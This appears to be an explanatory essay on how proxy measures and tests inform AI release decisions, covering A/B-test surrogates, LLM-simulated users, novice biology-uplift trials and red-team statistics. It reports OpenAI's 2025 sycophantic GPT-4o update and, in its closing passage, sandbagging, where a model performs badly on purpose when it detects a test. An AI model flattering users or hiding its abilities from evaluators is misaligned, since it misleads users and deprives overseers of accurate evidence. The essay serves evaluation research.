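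All 31 errors came from comparisons between models of different capability levels, which the formula takes into account. In the 78 comparisons between models of the same level, the raw score produced no such errors, and Li and colleagues could not show that the formula did better. Meta mostly wants help with these same-level comparisons, such as choosing between system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. The company uses the formula to decide what to test first, but still relies on experiments to decide what to launch.

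Mixing different kinds of change can also make a useless evaluation look good. If switching to a better model greatly raises both the score and the outcome, while small prompt edits barely affect either, the effects on the score and the outcome will be strongly correlated in the combined data, even if the score doesn't help distinguish good edits from bad ones or good switches from bad ones. Schultzberg constructs a case in which R² is 0 within each of two groups of changes and 0.81 when they are combined. For the same reason, a benchmark that ranks several generations of models correctly may be useless for judging a small update to one of them.

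### Why the rule needs random audits

Once a company adopts the rule, it releases the changes with the highest scores without A/B testing them. If high scores stop predicting benefits for users, the company has no data that would show it. Schultzberg proves that the remaining A/B tests are compatible with any rate of bad releases, from 0% to 100%.

Proxies do become less predictive in practice. Buyse and colleagues report that in 10 trials in advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease got worse explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained only 46%. A plausible reason is that patients had gained access to more treatments after their disease progressed. In software, developers may learn which features of a reply the judge scores highly and produce more of them without helping anyone.

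Schultzberg simulates that second case. Partway through the simulation, very large improvements in the score start to do less good and eventually do harm. The company still releases about 19 of every 150 candidate changes, but 31% of those released now fail to help, although the rule was meant to limit that share to 10%. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

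The solution is to test a random sample of the approved changes anyway. The company can release each sampled change immediately and keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison. Because the sample is random, the results are representative of everything the company releases. When the simulated company audits 40% of its releases this way, it detects the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four more rounds of 150 candidates. Auditing at such a high rate brings back some of the testing that the rule was meant to avoid.

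### Simulated participants

Some researchers want to replace the people in the experiment too. They ask a language model to play the part of a user, show it either the old or the new version, and record its response. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, treat the simulated response as a surrogate for the human one and give two conditions under which it reveals the effect on people:

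- **Surrogacy:** among people with the same background characteristics and the same simulated response, those who get the new version respond no differently from those who get the old one.
- **Comparability:** the relationship between simulated and human responses is the same in the new experiment as in the data from which the researchers learned it.

The simulated responses don't have to match the human ones. A model that always predicts twice as many clicks as people make would be fine, because researchers could learn the conversion from past experiments and apply it to new ones.

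Persson and colleagues tested this on 417 Upworthy experiments in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Among real readers, phrasing a headline as a question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predictions implied a fall of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect, even after averaging ten predictions per headline to reduce noise. Two flexible statistical methods for converting predictions into human responses raised the estimated fall to 0.079 and 0.072 points. Both are still roughly a third smaller than the human effect. Persson and colleagues say the gap is closed because the remaining difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a sizeable remaining bias.

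Headlines are also close to an ideal case, as Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* acknowledges. The outcome is a simple click, the treatments are short, similar texts, and thousands of past experiments are available. Few product teams have similar conditions. A conversion that works for one language model may also fail when the developer updates the model.

The method is hardest to justify for novel treatments, where it would save the most. Researchers can test surrogacy only on treatments for which they already have human responses. A new treatment may affect people in some way that the language model doesn't capture, and researchers can find this out only by collecting human responses to it. Persson and colleagues therefore recommend small human pilot studies, and larger ones when the treatment is more novel or a wrong decision would have more serious consequences. For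 high-stakes decisions about novel treatments, they would use the simulation only to generate ideas.

### Applying this to safety

The outcomes that companies track in A/B tests are often proxies themselves. Li and colleagues warn that engagement is not the same as welfare, since a user may come back because the first answer was useless. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that users in its A/B tests had seemed to like the model. Offline evaluations that perfectly predicted the A/B test results would therefore not have prevented this failure.

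Users also adapt to a model, which can make a better model look worse. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Hannah Li, 2026) gives the example of two models that write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine emails, but the first succeeds on 30% of difficult ones and the second on 70%. The second model's routine drafts are also more impressive, so its users start asking for difficult emails more often. In the next round it succeeds on only 72% of requests, compared with 83% for the first model. An A/B test that compared success rates would favour the first model, while an evaluation that gave both models the same requests would favour the second. With safety measures, adaptation could instead make a model look safer than it is. A model might produce fewer harmful answers only because it had put off the users who ask the riskiest questions, who may have gone to a competitor.

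The main obstacle to using the release rule for safety is the lack of past cases. Schultzberg's simulations assume 100 to 400 past changes with measured effects on both the score and the outcome. For most harms from AI, few changes to a model or its safeguards have a measured effect on that harm.

Serious harms are also rare, which makes the measurements very noisy. If 1 in 10,000 users is seriously harmed during an A/B test with 100,000 users in each group, each group will have about 10 cases, and the difference between them will have a standard deviation of about 4.5 from chance alone. If the true effects of typical changes have a standard deviation of 2 cases, the reliability of the test is only about 0.17. An evaluation with a true R² of 0.6 would then show an observed R² of about 0.10, even if the evaluation itself had no noise. If the victims are not users, as in fraud, the company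 may not see their losses in either group.

Audits are also harder to justify. Auditing a rejected change would mean giving users a version the evaluation had marked as dangerous. A company can audit the changes it approves. But a 10% risk of error is tolerable for customer support because the company can reverse a bad change, and the same risk may be far too high for a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons.

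Checking the judge is much easier to apply to safety. If a new model's harmful answers are subtler than the old one's, an automated judge may miss more of them, and the new model will look safer than it is. Labelling a sample of answers from both models would reveal this without exposing anyone to harm.

Companies can also validate predictions of how a model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and have a new model write the next reply. According to The Decoder, this method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether rates of undesired behaviour would rise or fall. This usefully checks a proxy against what happens after release, but the outcome is still the model's replies, not their effects on people. The conversations also come from users of the earlier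 model, so the simulation can't show how people will change their requests once they learn what the new model can do.

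## Laboratory biology: expert-level test scores and a trial with 153 novices

In early 2025, AI models began to outscore biologists on tests of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that models also beat experts on benchmarks about developing laboratory protocols. The fear is that such a model could coach an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. But these benchmarks don't involve novices or laboratory work. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

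Earlier studies with human participants mostly tested planning on paper. In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, experts, students and novices planned a hypothetical biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The differences in quality between the plans were small and not statistically significant, although the models' refusals may have hidden an effect. OpenAI ran a similar study that year with 50 experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. A later pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory took place in a real laboratory but had only ten participants, and studies this small can easily miss a moderate effect.

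### Answering questions with AI

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. They gave novices difficult problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with only the internet got about 5% right, and those who also had AI got over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, AI raised novices' score from 5.1% to 27.7%. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

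The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure appears to be an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so a rise in accuracy from 5% to 18% multiplies the odds by about 4.2 but accuracy by only 3.6.

The study of eight benchmarks also had only 57 participants. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating in a fixed order between working with AI and working without it. The other 47, who had a technical background and could program, did the longer coding tasks. Most did a single task and were randomly assigned to do it with or without AI.

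Alternating the conditions lets each person serve as their own comparison, so differences in ability cancel out. But the order was not randomised, so participants could work out which condition came next. Something they learned from AI in one task might also have helped them in the next one without it. Most of the ten earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they may not have tried very hard when they had no AI. These problems seem unlikely to explain a fivefold difference on the virology test. The effect on answering questions is probably real and large, but ten people are a weak basis for estimating its size among novices in general.

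AI models working alone usually did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology benchmark, the models scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices with AI, so the participants got only part of what the models could offer. In one long virology task, AI did not help (53% with it and 58% without). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the key research paper, which left little for AI to find. Refusals seem to have been a minor obstacle, since 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

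This study's outcome was still a benchmark score, even though people produced it. A novice who picks the right answer about a failed experiment may be unable to do the experiment.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested that directly in the summer of 2025, in a trial for the nonprofit Active Site. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which ran without their usual safety filters. All participants took four hours of training in how to use AI before they learned which group they were in.

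They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks. Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing virus particles. The virus was harmless. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find out which methods, materials and equipment to use.

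Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected samples under coded names and mixed the two groups' samples together before assessment. The blinding mattered because Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success at virus production after the trial had ended. They did so before learning who was in which group, so they could not have picked a threshold that favoured either group.

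The main analysis estimates the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being offered a treatment, whether or not the person used it. The analysis includes the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, because dropping them could have made the groups less comparable. Four people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

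Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row shows the primary outcome, which Hong and colleagues specified in advance. Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

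Cell culture gives the best evidence that AI helped. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But people knew their group when they decided whether to keep attending, and AI may have influenced who stayed, so this comparison is less trustworthy than the one that includes everybody.

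### What the trial rules out

The ratio of the two success rates for the core tasks is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If novices with only the internet truly succeed 6.6% of the time, the trial's results are compatible with AI lowering that rate to 1.6% or raising it to 17%. The trial therefore does not show that AI is useless. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

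The researchers who ran the trial had expected many more people to succeed. They chose its size by assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict the success rates before the results were known. The median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

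The trial's planning assumptions and the median forecasts both imply that AI roughly doubles the success rate, and a doubling lies well within the interval. But they also imply rises of 22 and 15 percentage points, respectively, and the trial does rule those out. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the effect of AI between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 7.

The ratio may matter more for estimating risk. If expected harm is proportional to an attacker's chance of success, a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% doubles the expected harm, and this trial could easily have missed a rise that large.

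The trial also makes it unlikely that gains on computer-based questions carry over in full to the laboratory. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study used models from the same period and became about three and a half times as accurate, which is above the trial's upper limit of 2.62. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is the closest available.

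Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of their forecasters again after the results were in. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half did not change their estimate. A small change seems right because the result was surprising but imprecise.

After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to try to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

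This estimate uses far more data than one based on the nine people who completed the core tasks, but it assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are similar. The results for cell culture and cloning give some reason to doubt that. Modest effects on single tasks could also compound into a larger effect on a whole project. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of three successive tasks by 1.42, completing all three would become 2.9 times as likely. The trial shows no sign of such compounding, since the same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

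### Getting further without finishing

Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also looked at how far everyone got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people move through the steps of a task, and a group that gets ahead at the first step will tend to stay ahead at the next few. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

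The one exception was the final step of cloning, which slightly fewer people in the AI group completed, although the group was ahead at every earlier step of that task. Someone who used progress as a proxy for success would have concluded that AI helped with cloning. Progress could still matter outside the trial, because an attacker who is stuck near the end after eight weeks can keep working.

Heavier AI users were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Their odds of success were 1.39 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more AI use produces better results. The evidence is weak because access to AI was randomized but the amount each person used it was not. Struggling participants may have asked more questions, which would make heavy use look less helpful than it was.

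The participants' own opinions suggest a modest effect. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. One possible reason is that video is better than text at showing people how to handle cells. Another is that the AI models gave bad advice.

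### Wrong advice before the laboratory work began

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published evidence for the second explanation. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations from the cloning task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. This part of the task is purely computational, so one would expect a language model to be most useful here.

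By the original count, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, 56 requested the right ones, and only 12 succeeded. This suggested that most people failed for lack of manual skill. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used a method that could not have worked. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage rises from 12 out of 56 (21%) to 12 out of 29 (41%).

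Hong and colleagues also noticed that the models often gave wrong answers in this task. They had picked these models partly for their high scores on benchmarks, including one about cloning, so the cloning benchmark was a poor guide even to the part of the work that needs no laboratory. The way novices phrase their questions may be part of the reason. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do.

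The new count is good evidence that many people failed before manual skill could have made a difference. But 41% is not an estimate of how often participants would have succeeded if AI had given them all the right advice, because the 29 were not a random sample. After the trial began, they had gotten something right, and whatever helped them do that may also have helped them with the lab work.

Suppose that 60 people request materials, of whom half are careful and half are careless. Careful people usually choose the right materials and then succeed half of the time. Careless people rarely choose the right materials and never succeed:

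| | Careful | Careless | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Choose the right materials | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Succeed | 12 (50% of 24) | 0 | 12 (40% of 30) |
| Would succeed if everyone had the right materials | 15 (50% of 30) | 0 | 15 (25% of 60) |

These numbers are close to the real ones. Someone who applied the 40% success rate to everyone would expect correct advice to produce 24 successes, but it would produce only 15.

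The 41% estimate could also be too low. If some of the 29 found the right combination only in the last week and then ran out of time, correct advice at the start would have raised their success rate above that. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people who used the wrong materials would have failed anyway, and say only that the rate could be "as high as 41%".

Recounting the internet group in the same way would not fully solve the problem. If AI had helped some careless people choose correctly, the people left in the AI group would be less careful on average than those left in the internet group, and AI would seem to make people worse at laboratory work. The heart-drug example had the same flaw, because patients with equal numbers of premature beats differed in other ways between the two arms. To learn how much bad advice lowered the participants' success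 rate, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of them the correct list of materials and see how many more succeed.

### Would newer models help more?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and infer that a new trial could find more uplift. An increase is plausible because a wrong choice of materials made success impossible, so removing that obstacle should help at least some people.

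The size of the gain from better cloning advice is much harder to predict. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of the internet group. If those 60 were like the people in the example, only 15 (19%) would have completed it, barely above the internet group's rate.

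Other tasks would also have limited the effect on the primary result. Only 14 people in the AI group succeeded at virus production, so even if everyone in the group had completed the cloning task, at most 18% could have completed all three core tasks. That would still be nearly three times the internet group's rate. Newer models might also improve virus production, but the reanalysis of the cloning task can't show whether they would.

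People disagree about how much practical inexperience would still hold novices back. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that it is a weak safeguard, because the simplest routes to biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. Without AI, more than half of the internet group taught themselves cell culture, which people often assume takes hands-on instruction. But only 12% of that group succeeded at virus production, even though they were given a well-equipped laboratory and all the materials.

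Recent benchmarks suggest that AI models still have weaknesses that would matter in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a decision point and asked them what to do next. The best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it. An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw data. The company warns that older benchmarks use images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

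These are proxies too, and a new trial would be more informative than any of them. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating its study but does not appear to have published a follow-up by early December 2026. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' second survey expected little change. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models and 11% for one in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis appeared and had just learned that their first forecasts were too high, so they may have overcorrected.

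A repeat could also find more uplift because people get better at using AI. METR points out that a trial measures both what a model can do and how well the participants use it. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But the number of images people uploaded did not predict success at cell culture, so it's unclear how much uploading images would have helped them.

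### Correlates of uplift

Researchers can't run an eight-week trial for every new model. METR reports that companies launched four leading models while the Active Site trial was in progress, and that a four-person team needed more than a year to set it up. Cost was a smaller problem. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between METR's estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, an older biology benchmark unrelated to Reilly and colleagues' LabBench. But evaluators can cheaply reuse a benchmark on the next model, whereas each trial needs new participants.

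SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* therefore suggests using a small number of trials to determine which benchmarks to trust. It uses the term "correlate of uplift" for a benchmark result that tracks the uplift found in human trials. The term comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an easily measured immune response, such as antibody levels, that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine prevents disease. Once they have established one, they can judge a modified vaccine from blood samples without waiting to see who falls ill.

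The analogy is imperfect because antibodies can help prevent an infection without the patient doing anything, whereas a model's knowledge helps only if the user asks for it, recognises it and acts on it. Two models with the same score could therefore give very different amounts of uplift if one is better at understanding confused questions.

SecureBio proposes starting from a trial's records. If a model didn't help participants avoid a common mistake, researchers can check whether it also fails a benchmark question about that mistake, and whether a newer model passes. The reanalysis of the cloning task is a first step. It suggests that a useful benchmark should include questions worded the way novices ask them. But the reanalysis connects the models' answers only to what happened in one trial, and doesn't show that a higher score would lead to more successes.

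To show that, researchers need several models, each with both a benchmark score and a measured effect on people (the trial-level surrogacy that software companies look for in their past A/B tests). The Active Site trial provides only one such effect, because participants could switch freely between models. A trial designed to find a correlate would randomly assign each participant to a single model and include some older and weaker models so that the scores varied widely. METR says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward, since most of the costs are fixed. But each extra group would need enough participants to give a useful estimate.

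Noise would be a serious problem if these trials used the same primary outcome. On a logarithmic scale, which statisticians use for ratios, the standard error of the Active Site result is about 0.61. Suppose that the true effects of different models have a standard deviation of 0.3 on that scale, which means that a typical model's effect is about a third above or a quarter below the average. The reliability of each measured effect is then

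0.3² / (0.3² + 0.61²) ≈ 0.2

Even a benchmark that predicted the true effects perfectly would appear to explain only about 20% of the variation between models. Effects on cell culture can be measured much more precisely, with a standard error only about a fifth as large, because more than half of the participants succeeded at it. But growing cells is further from making a virus, so a measure that correlates with uplift in cell culture might be a poor predictor of uplift in the whole process.

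Researchers would then have to test the correlate on a model not used to find it. They could use the benchmark score to predict the uplift and publish the prediction before the next trial began, as Parry and colleagues' forecasters did from their own judgement. They would also need to repeat the check from time to time, because a correlate may stop working when models reach the top of the benchmark's scale or when developers train them on similar questions. METR proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, with benchmarks covering the models released in between.

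The result from novices may not hold for people with more training. Biologists can spot bad answers and ask better questions, so a model that scores well might help them more than it helps novices, or they might need less help. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects these to be substantially harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

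## Release decisions: what test results allow a company to conclude

AI companies release models far more often than anyone can run a laboratory trial, so they have to choose safeguards with incomplete evidence about how a model affects people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published much of its reasoning about biological weapons.

Anthropic makes release decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that dates from September 2023. Under the policy's original "if-then" principle, the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. This threshold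 describes a causal effect on people, but the company has to judge it mostly from tests of the model.

### Ruling out a capability

An easy test can rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish that a model has it. If every model that could coach a novice through making a virus would also pass a virology quiz, then a model that fails the quiz can't be dangerous in that way. A model that passes might be dangerous, or it might only be good at answering quiz questions.

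Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models would give novices severe uplift. Nearly all of these dangerous models pass a quick test, but so do 60% of the harmless ones:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 98 | 2 |
| Harmless models | 540 | 360 |
| Share that are dangerous | 15% | 0.6% |

Failing the test cuts the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.6%, while passing raises it only to 15%. As models improve, more harmless ones also pass. Once almost all of them do, a pass leaves the probability at about 10%.

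Anthropic built this logic into its policy in October 2024. It replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger the safeguards too early. If the company could not make that case, it had to add the safeguards, even without proof that the model was dangerous.

### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

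When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic later described the decision as precautionary, because the model's better test results meant the company could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds.

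Part of the evidence was a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. According to a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people without AI, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 1.7 times as high. Only the Opus 4 result was statistically significant, but establishing that Opus 4 gives more uplift than Sonnet 4 would take a direct comparison between the two.

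These ratios are hard to interpret for other reasons too. The review lists the number of participants as "not provided". An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a ratio of 1.5 in this trial but 2.1 in a similar trial for its own release. The estimates therefore seem to depend heavily on the participants or the scoring. The trial also scored written plans, and a plan whose score rises from 20 to 50 out of 100 still would not work if one essential step is wrong.

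The policy required a case that Opus 4 was safe, and a significant increase in scores makes that case harder to defend, even though the trial would have been a poor basis for claiming that the model was dangerous.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic (2026) admitted when it published version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026 that thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough for a strong argument that the risk was high. The company had supported the Active Site laboratory trial to get better evidence, but considered the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

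Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. The uncertainty justified restricting its own models but was a weak argument for restricting everyone else's.

An Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), shows that a company may learn little when a model passes a test. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only the internet, some used an unreleased model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

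The model's instructions passed the study's test for expert-level quality in all four domains, but the model provided "material uplift" (the study's term) only for radiological weapons. Experts rated the instructions as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases, 68% of radiological cases and 19% of biological cases, all above the 10% threshold. The proxy therefore could not distinguish radiological weapons, where the model provided material uplift, from chemical weapons, where it did not. Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters before releasing it more widely, and in repeat tests the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

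The finding of no material uplift in biology is weaker than it sounds. To count as material uplift, AI had to improve the same measure by at least 10% of its scale both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Both improvements also had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. If each comparison had a 70% chance of detecting a real effect on some measure, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 49% of the time. A rule this strict reduces false alarms but misses more real effects, which seems the wrong priority for weapons that could kill thousands of people.

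### What company and official rules require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, sets no pass mark on any biology test. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. It does promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what its competitors do.

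The policy also has a threshold for new kinds of weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of one of the few hundred or so specialists whose expertise such a weapon would otherwise require. Trials with novices provide little evidence about this threshold, because novices could fail even with a model that would greatly help a team of recent PhDs.

Replacing fixed tests with arguments lets evaluators drop a benchmark when it stops being informative, but it also makes the policy harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, argues that the old system had a worse problem. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause development, so the company had an incentive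 not to make that declaration. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer it to a promise that the company would not keep.

OpenAI's framework, as quoted by Vaccaro and colleagues, sets an explicitly causal standard: whether the company's models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create biological threats. A benchmark score alone can't establish whether a model provides such assistance.

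The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fills in the details of the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers are expected to produce Safety and Security Reports, which Williams and Freund consider broadly similar to the Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's reports describe the test results, the safeguards and the company's overall judgement of the risk. If the EU reports work the same way, a proxy test is one piece of evidence in a written assessment, much as it is under Anthropic's policy.

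Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold could soon matter more. In August 2026, according to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic said it was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for significantly assisting people who seek chemical or biological weapons. The company could decide to act this way without having established that the models had crossed it. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation to slow AI development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that this would include blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A regulator enforcing such a law would need to decide what to do when it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold.

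### What a clean result rules out

Companies also test whether their safeguards work, usually by sending a model many harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 such requests. A model that refused all of them would have a count of zero.

If the true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

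(1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.57%

A model that answers one harmful request in 174 could still pass with a perfect record. When a model refuses every request in a large test, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is about 3 divided by the number of requests, so lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 refusals in a row.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that clean results are still good evidence against common failures. A model that fails 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of answering 520 requests without a failure. But a rare failure may be enough for a determined attacker. At a failure rate of 0.57%, someone making 200 independent attempts would have a 68% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

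The 0.57% limit is also too low if the requests resemble each other. Benchmark designers often write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. If the 520 requests came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they would provide roughly as much information as 520 / 1.9 ≈ 274 independent requests, and the limit would rise to about 1.1%.

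A larger sample gives a tighter upper bound on the failure rate, but only for requests like those in the benchmark. Attackers will look for kinds of request that the benchmark left out, and the bound does not apply to those.

### Capabilities that a test fails to bring out

Low scores are the reassuring result in tests of dangerous knowledge. SecureBio warns that these scores are typically lower bounds, because a motivated user may get more out of a model by giving it web search, further training or better instructions. Anthropic's public record of policy updates (2026) includes a 2024 admission that some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that this had led it to greatly underestimate its models' abilities.

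When testers use poor technique, a failed test is weaker evidence that a model is harmless. In the earlier example, only 2 of the 100 dangerous models failed the quick test. If weak instructions made 20 of the dangerous models fail and the harmless models scored as before, 20 of the 380 models that failed would be dangerous, or 5.3% instead of 0.6%.

A model may also perform badly on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the test adds little evidence if the model hides its ability every time. SecureBio adds that a company could suppress a model's performance on a test where a high score would trigger costly safeguards, while the underlying ability continued to grow.

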